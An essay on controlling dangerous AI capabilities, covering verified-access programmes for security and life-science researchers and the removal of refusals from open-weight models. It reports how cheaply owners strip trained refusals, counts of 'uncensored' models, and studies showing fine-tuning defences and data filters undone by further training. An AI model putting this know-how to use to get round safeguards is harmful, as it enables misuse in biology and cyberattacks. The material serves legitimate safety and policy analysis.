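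The two-day and two-week figures are targets, and Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it in the meantime. The wait matters because applicants have legitimate work to do and the skill to get around a block. The research and advisory firm Forrester predicted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the first document security teams would share about Fable 5 would be a list of prompts for bypassing its fallbacks. If a tester's contract starts on Monday, a three-week approval does little to remove the incentive to bypass the block. If approval took two days, many people would probably rather apply.

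The earliest scheme has grown. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to a preview of Mythos in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software, and Forrester reports that it had 150 partners by June.

OpenAI's counterpart for security specialists is Trusted Access for Cyber, which likewise keeps monitoring on and the most dangerous help blocked.

### Programmes for life scientists

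Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research and development. On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the American government, but did not say how many. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the life sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, described the programme in early September as an invitation-only trial whose vetting process Anthropic had explained only in general terms. Anthropic has since described it as giving life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

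Mythos also has classifiers. According to IntuitionLabs, they cover the same categories as Fable's but use a different threshold, so an approved biologist can still have a request blocked. Safeguards in other fields, such as cybersecurity, stay in place.

One of OpenAI's routes is the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. If OpenAI approves the application, the models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects (those with both beneficial and harmful applications), but they still withhold help with weapons.

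Organisations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form without an existing account. The form covers OpenAI's mainline models. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers for the most advanced life science research, has a separate application. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission. Approved organisations may use the access only for the legitimate work described in their application, such as vaccine development, genomics or supervised teaching.

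### From a blocked request to access

Suppose a virologist at an American university asks Fable 5.1 in September 2026 to help compare versions of a viral protein for a vaccine project. The classifier blocks the request, and the virologist sees a notice that Opus 5 has answered instead. Rewording the question is unlikely to help for long, because the classifier has correctly identified it as virology.

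The virologist might have noticed that Anthropic was offering scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats. The head of an academic laboratory could apply and then add the rest of the group. These seats made Claude cheaper but didn't loosen its safeguards. Biologists and chemists on the plan were still limited to Opus-class models for their research.

The next step was the Life Sciences Verification Program, which was then still enrolling its first participants by invitation. Applicants to Anthropic's verification programmes now start at its Verification Portal, which lists the programmes available to their account. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, an organisation that uses the Console, Anthropic's platform for developers, receives a grant and must assign it to particular workspaces before access takes effect. The virologist would therefore need the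 university's administrator to assign the grant to the laboratory's workspace. Mythos should then help with the protein comparison, unless its own classifier blocks the request.

The virologist could also apply to OpenAI, but someone with authority to bind the institution must sign the form. At a university, that probably means the research office or its lawyers. The university must attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insiders, and a named person who oversees the access. It also agrees to cover certain costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim, unless it is a government body legally barred from doing so. If the legal department is cautious, its review of that clause could easily take longer than OpenAI's review of the science.

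If OpenAI approves the application, the virologist can work on the vaccine project as described. If the laboratory later takes up a different virus, the university may have to tell OpenAI, since the terms require it to report material changes. The university must also report any suspected misuse, such as a former student still logging in, within 24 hours.

### Comparison with an authorised bypass

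Verified access suspends a block for a whole category of work, whereas an authorised bypass in a chemical plant suspends one interlock for one job once someone has analysed the danger.

| Element | Chemical plant | Anthropic's security programme | OpenAI's biology form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | The person who approves it | The applicant, plus the team and its lead for many Red Team applicants | A contact and a person who oversees access |
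| Stated purpose | One job | The team's security work | The research in the application |
| Time limit | Hours or days | No general end date | An access period of unstated length |
| Record | A log entry and a display | Stored conversations, with some exemptions | The application, and reports of misuse |
| Restoration | Removal and a test after the job | Withdrawal by the company or the administrator | Suspension or termination by the company |

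Verified access includes a named person and a stated purpose, but both are looser than on a permit. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work. Red Team Access is closer to a permit, because only members of the team named in the application may use it. It also requires somebody to approve each test in advance, which gives each job a purpose, but Anthropic relies on the organisation to enforce this requirement.

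Stored conversations are better records than a plant's interlock logs in one respect, because they show what someone did with a bypass and not only that it happened.

The time limit is the weakest element. Individual approvals may have an end date, but the general rules of these two programmes don't set one. A penetration test usually has agreed dates, so a company could let the access expire when the contract ends. Research projects last longer, but requiring annual renewal would still identify people who had changed jobs or projects.

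The programme also mostly lacks a way to restore the ordinary safeguards, since nobody has to switch them back on when the work is finished. The one automatic restoration happens when an organisation exceeds its user limit in the Claude Console. Anthropic then cuts off the programme in all the organisation's workspaces until it is back within the limit. But an organisation whose 20 users finished their project months ago would keep its access.

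Anthropic separates the looser safeguards from everyday work. An administrator can't assign a grant to the Console's default workspace, and Anthropic advises organisations to give each tier its own workspace and to give most employees no grant. The arrangement is much like a milling machine's setup mode, which the employer can restrict with a key.

A permit also requires an analysis of the particular job, and checking the person can't replace that. The supervisor at Sterigenics had the password but misunderstood the process, and a verified scientist can make a similar mistake in good faith. The main substitute precaution is the remaining classifiers, which cover only the dangers their developers have thought of.

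### Stolen and lent accounts

Someone who steals a verified account, or a colleague who borrows one, gets the looser safeguards without passing any check. The selfie helps verify the applicant, but it doesn't show who is using the account a month later.

Anthropic responds by making stolen credentials less useful. Defense Access requires a second proof of identity at login, and organisations must replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for this tier and require login methods that resist phishing. For Red Team Access, organisations must also carry out background checks and use devices they control. However, organisations attest to these measures themselves, so a careless one could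 confirm measures it hasn't taken.

Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk of a lost account. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing control of an account, a team of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one loss per year, a team of 75 about 7%, and a company with 1,000 verified users about 63%. The tier without a default user limit unlocks less, which is a sensible compromise.

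A security firm might also lend its access commercially, by letting clients use the model through its own product. Anthropic requires separate approval for any work for customers, and so far approves only services in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw output.

None of these measures stops an employee who passed the checks honestly and later turns malicious. To stop such an employee, the companies depend on monitoring and reports from colleagues.

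### Independent and foreign researchers

*Mythos the rise of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that biology should not belong to the companies that can pay for it, and mentions therapies for diseases that affect only a few people a year. Forrester made a related complaint that the restricted release had widened the gap between haves and have-nots in security.

Access depends more on institutional standing than on money, since a company can't pay to skip the vetting. OpenAI's biology form is for organisations, so a virologist who has left a university would need a new institution before applying. Anthropic's security programme is more open. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software can get Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, but they can't get the higher tiers, even if they are as skilled as the testers at a large firm.

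Institutions provide safeguards that individuals can't easily replace, such as colleagues who may notice misuse and an employer who can be held responsible. A company could extend access to independent researchers by letting a university or professional body sponsor and supervise them.

Foreign researchers faced a more obvious barrier, because when Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad. According to its current guide, the security programme accepts passports and national identity cards and doesn't restrict applications to Americans. But the government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access, which could still make that tier hard for a foreign power company to get, however much it needs it.

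### Company discretion

Forrester also objected that Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable risk for security and research teams worldwide, without any real public governance. Anthropic's terms support this description, since they let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI reserves the right to take any action it considers necessary for safety, security or its business, including ending access without a refund. Rejected applicants to Anthropic's security programme can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

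A developer needs to act fast when an unauthorized person seems to be using an account. If it had to wait for an outside panel, a thief could use the model for weeks. This justifies immediate suspension, but it is a weaker argument against an independent review afterwards, when a laboratory may have lost months of work to a false alarm.

Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the limits are in the right place. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong analysis of the model's chemical and biological risks, says that Anthropic let third parties examine a nearly final version for several other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. The reviewers wanted one because Anthropic's own conclusion depended largely on subjective evidence. The government's involvement provides some outside scrutiny, but the government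 is not neutral, as Anthropic found in June when export controls made its models unavailable to everyone.

### Privacy

Verified users often have more confidential information to protect than ordinary users. A penetration tester's conversations may describe a client's unfixed security flaws, and a virologist's may contain unpublished results. But the programmes rely on monitoring, so the people with the most sensitive work have to let the company keep records of it.

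In June, before the current security tiers, Forrester reported that Anthropic would keep all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised no retention. Anthropic said that it logged each time a person viewed the data, did not train new models on it, and deleted it after 30 days in almost all cases. It wanted the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce needless blocks.

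Some organisations have since received exemptions, and Anthropic has developed a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a longer-term answer. Customers store the conversations in cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff do any human review. Anthropic says the system still detects misuse and gives customers the same privacy as if Anthropic kept no data.

This arrangement works well for a bank with a separate security department, but it would work less well for a small laboratory, where the person who reviews the flagged conversations might also have written them.

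## Open-weight models: refusals in the hands of the owner

Verified access depends on the company running the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up that control, because anyone can download an open-weight model, run it offline and change it. The download includes only the safeguards trained into the parameters, not the developer's classifiers, account rules or monitoring.

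Someone with a copy of an open-weight model is much like a factory owner who can rewire a lathe. But an inspector can find the spare key in a factory's interlock, whereas nobody else sees what happens to a downloaded model. The developer can't recall the copies either, whereas Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026. Changing the model may not count as defeat in the strict sense, because many licences allow it.

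Owners can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals with little loss of general ability. They can also put the altered version online for thousands of others, who need no skill to use it, whereas a worker who defeats a door switch changes only one machine.

### How many altered models people share

Most counts of models with altered refusals come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 models there with their refusals removed or weakened. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 model pages. Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

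*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, counts 3,471 uncensored models published between January 2024 and March 2026, and separately counts 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models had tags indicating removed safeguards in July 2026.

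These totals can't show a trend, because each count used different search terms and treated copies differently. They are also approximate. 10a Labs had an AI model sort its search results, and nobody checked the sorting by hand.

In 10a Labs' data, people published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025, when a tool appeared that automated the work, and about 338 a month afterwards. People's reasons for wanting such models are unlikely to have changed so abruptly, so the increase is some evidence that the difficulty of defeating a safeguard matters as well as the motive. New open-weight models also came out in those months, which may explain part of the increase.

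Lin and colleagues found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Downloads varied widely between models, and the tenth most popular alone had about 2.6 million. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of users. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for each new one, so one person could account for hundreds of downloads a year. Download counts can also miss users, because Hugging Face doesn't count copies that people share elsewhere. According to the headline of *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), a post by the co-founder of a security company, millions of people download dangerous models, but the text refers only to millions of downloads.

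These counts all exclude people who alter a model and don't share it, who may have the most to hide. The counts also don't cover what anyone asked the models to do.

### Why people make and use them

The developer of one tool for removing refusals gave reasons of principle in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. He compared AI to a search engine, objected to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argued that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would entrench their power. Few of the drivers who bypassed the 1974 seat-belt interlock mentioned principle, but people who build such tools may have different motives from people who use them.

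The evidence about users is mostly anecdotal. NPR's examples include people making pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a user of a crime forum who wanted help with scam calls. NPR also quotes experts who see legitimate uses in security research and in simulating terrorist attacks for the police.

10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended altered models. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document processing 16%. The firm classified 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Some people who process documents may want a model that won't stop at a violent passage, but the data don't show how many. Fraudsters are also unlikely to publish their software, so the malicious share of actual use could be higher or lower than 25%.

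Hugging Face bans models designed for cyberattacks, but that rule doesn't necessarily cover a model without refusals. According to Stokel-Walker, in October 2026 the site removed one model advertised for offensive hacking and left similar ones up. Removing an original does little about its copies, which average 2.4 per original. Three accounts published 52% of the copies that 10a Labs found, so a host could reduce the supply faster by acting against the large redistributors, though this would affect legitimate users too.

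The consequences of removing a model's refusals depend on what the model can do. Stokel-Walker reports an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, produced working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

### Training that makes removal costly

One defence is to train a model so that later changes affect its behaviour less. Like a coded actuator on a guard door, this is meant to make the safeguard harder to defeat.

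Defences against further training have so far added little protection. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier defences and concluded that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo them. In each step, the computer adjusts the model's parameters after processing a small batch of text. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two defences designed to resist further training as still brittle, although adding another layer of protection to one of them helped somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which that same defence made a model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

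Researchers test defences in different ways, which makes it hard to tell which is best. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to correct this by testing 21 models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering. Developers seldom publish such tests themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying, before release, to undo its safeguards through further training.

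A likely reason these defences fail is that the model still has the dangerous knowledge. Training it to refuse, or to seem ignorant, mostly changes how it responds, and a little more training can undo that.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Engineers prefer removing a hazard to guarding it. If a press opens by only a few millimetres, no finger fits inside, so the press needs no interlock that an operator could defeat. Developers can similarly filter text about a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that the model learns much less about it. If an owner later removes the model's refusals, it will respond to questions about the subject but lack the information to answer them.

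O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without a filter. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training because they contained terms associated with biological threats. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and about as well on unrelated subjects.

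Next, the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. Still, 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train each model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text.

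O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but think obtaining the text could be the main obstacle. The relatively harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to produce. This obstacle is smaller where the data are already public, as they mostly are for the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predictions about viruses but hardly affected their predictions about other proteins. Further training restored the lost ability for about $80 or less.

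Two other experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about a thirtieth.

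In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined the two defences. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of those documents during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing the combination took 20 times as much further training as undoing the filter alone.

| Experiment | Largest model | What researchers left out | Resistance to further training | Loss of other abilities |
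|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Documents related to biological threats | Substantial for up to 305 million tokens | None observed in unrelated subjects |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | 13 times that of a method that tries to erase knowledge after training | Slight in biology, none noticeable elsewhere |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical documents, plus training against them | 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone | Small in general, larger in biology |
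| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to about $80 of computing | Almost none for other proteins |

The token counts in the table aren't comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well they predicted medical text. The models were also far smaller than the leading open-weight ones. In the three 2026 experiments, the defence either had a greater effect on the unwanted subject or withstood further training better as models got larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

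Sharing weakens all these defences. If undoing a filter costs $80, only the first person has to pay, because that person can upload the restored model for everyone else. A defence would therefore have to cost more to undo than the most determined person is willing to spend.

### Knowledge supplied at run time

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, but models with an additional defence, which disrupts how they process such text, did badly. No model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

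This objection is weaker than it may seem, because someone who has found the right document could read it without a model's help. The objection becomes stronger as models get better at combining many documents and explaining how to apply them.

Filtering is also unsuitable for many kinds of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise facts found in few documents but doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies such as abusive language. A scam call requires little specialist knowledge, and a developer could hardly remove everything useful for writing malicious software without making the model a worse programmer. Many of the projects that 10a Labs found, including the chatbots and cybersecurity tools, would probably work nearly as well with a filtered model.

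### The loss to legitimate science

A model that knows little virology is less useful to a virologist, just as a press that opens only a few millimetres can't shape large parts. Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument", and both medical experiments reduced ability in neighbouring areas of biology. A refusal can have exceptions for verified users, but a filtered model lacks the knowledge no matter who is using it.

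In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this. During training, they direct most of what a model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate module, which the developer can later remove. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced the five needed to make separate filtered models. The models without a module also resisted further training about as well as filtered ones, but this result comes from a test with only about half a million tokens.

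A developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version to verified scientists. But it would have to keep the module on its own computers, because anyone who received a copy could share it. Virologists would then depend on a company's approval again, which open-weight models let researchers avoid. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for models that a company runs itself, in which trusted users get a filtered model connected to a database of the missing knowledge. This would be a beneficial application of the model's ability to use information it is given.

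*Position* (2026) raises the political objection that the same filters can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. Someone who filters a public collection of text can also influence models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Publishing a filter's rules would let outsiders check for this, though very detailed rules could also help people find the dangerous material.
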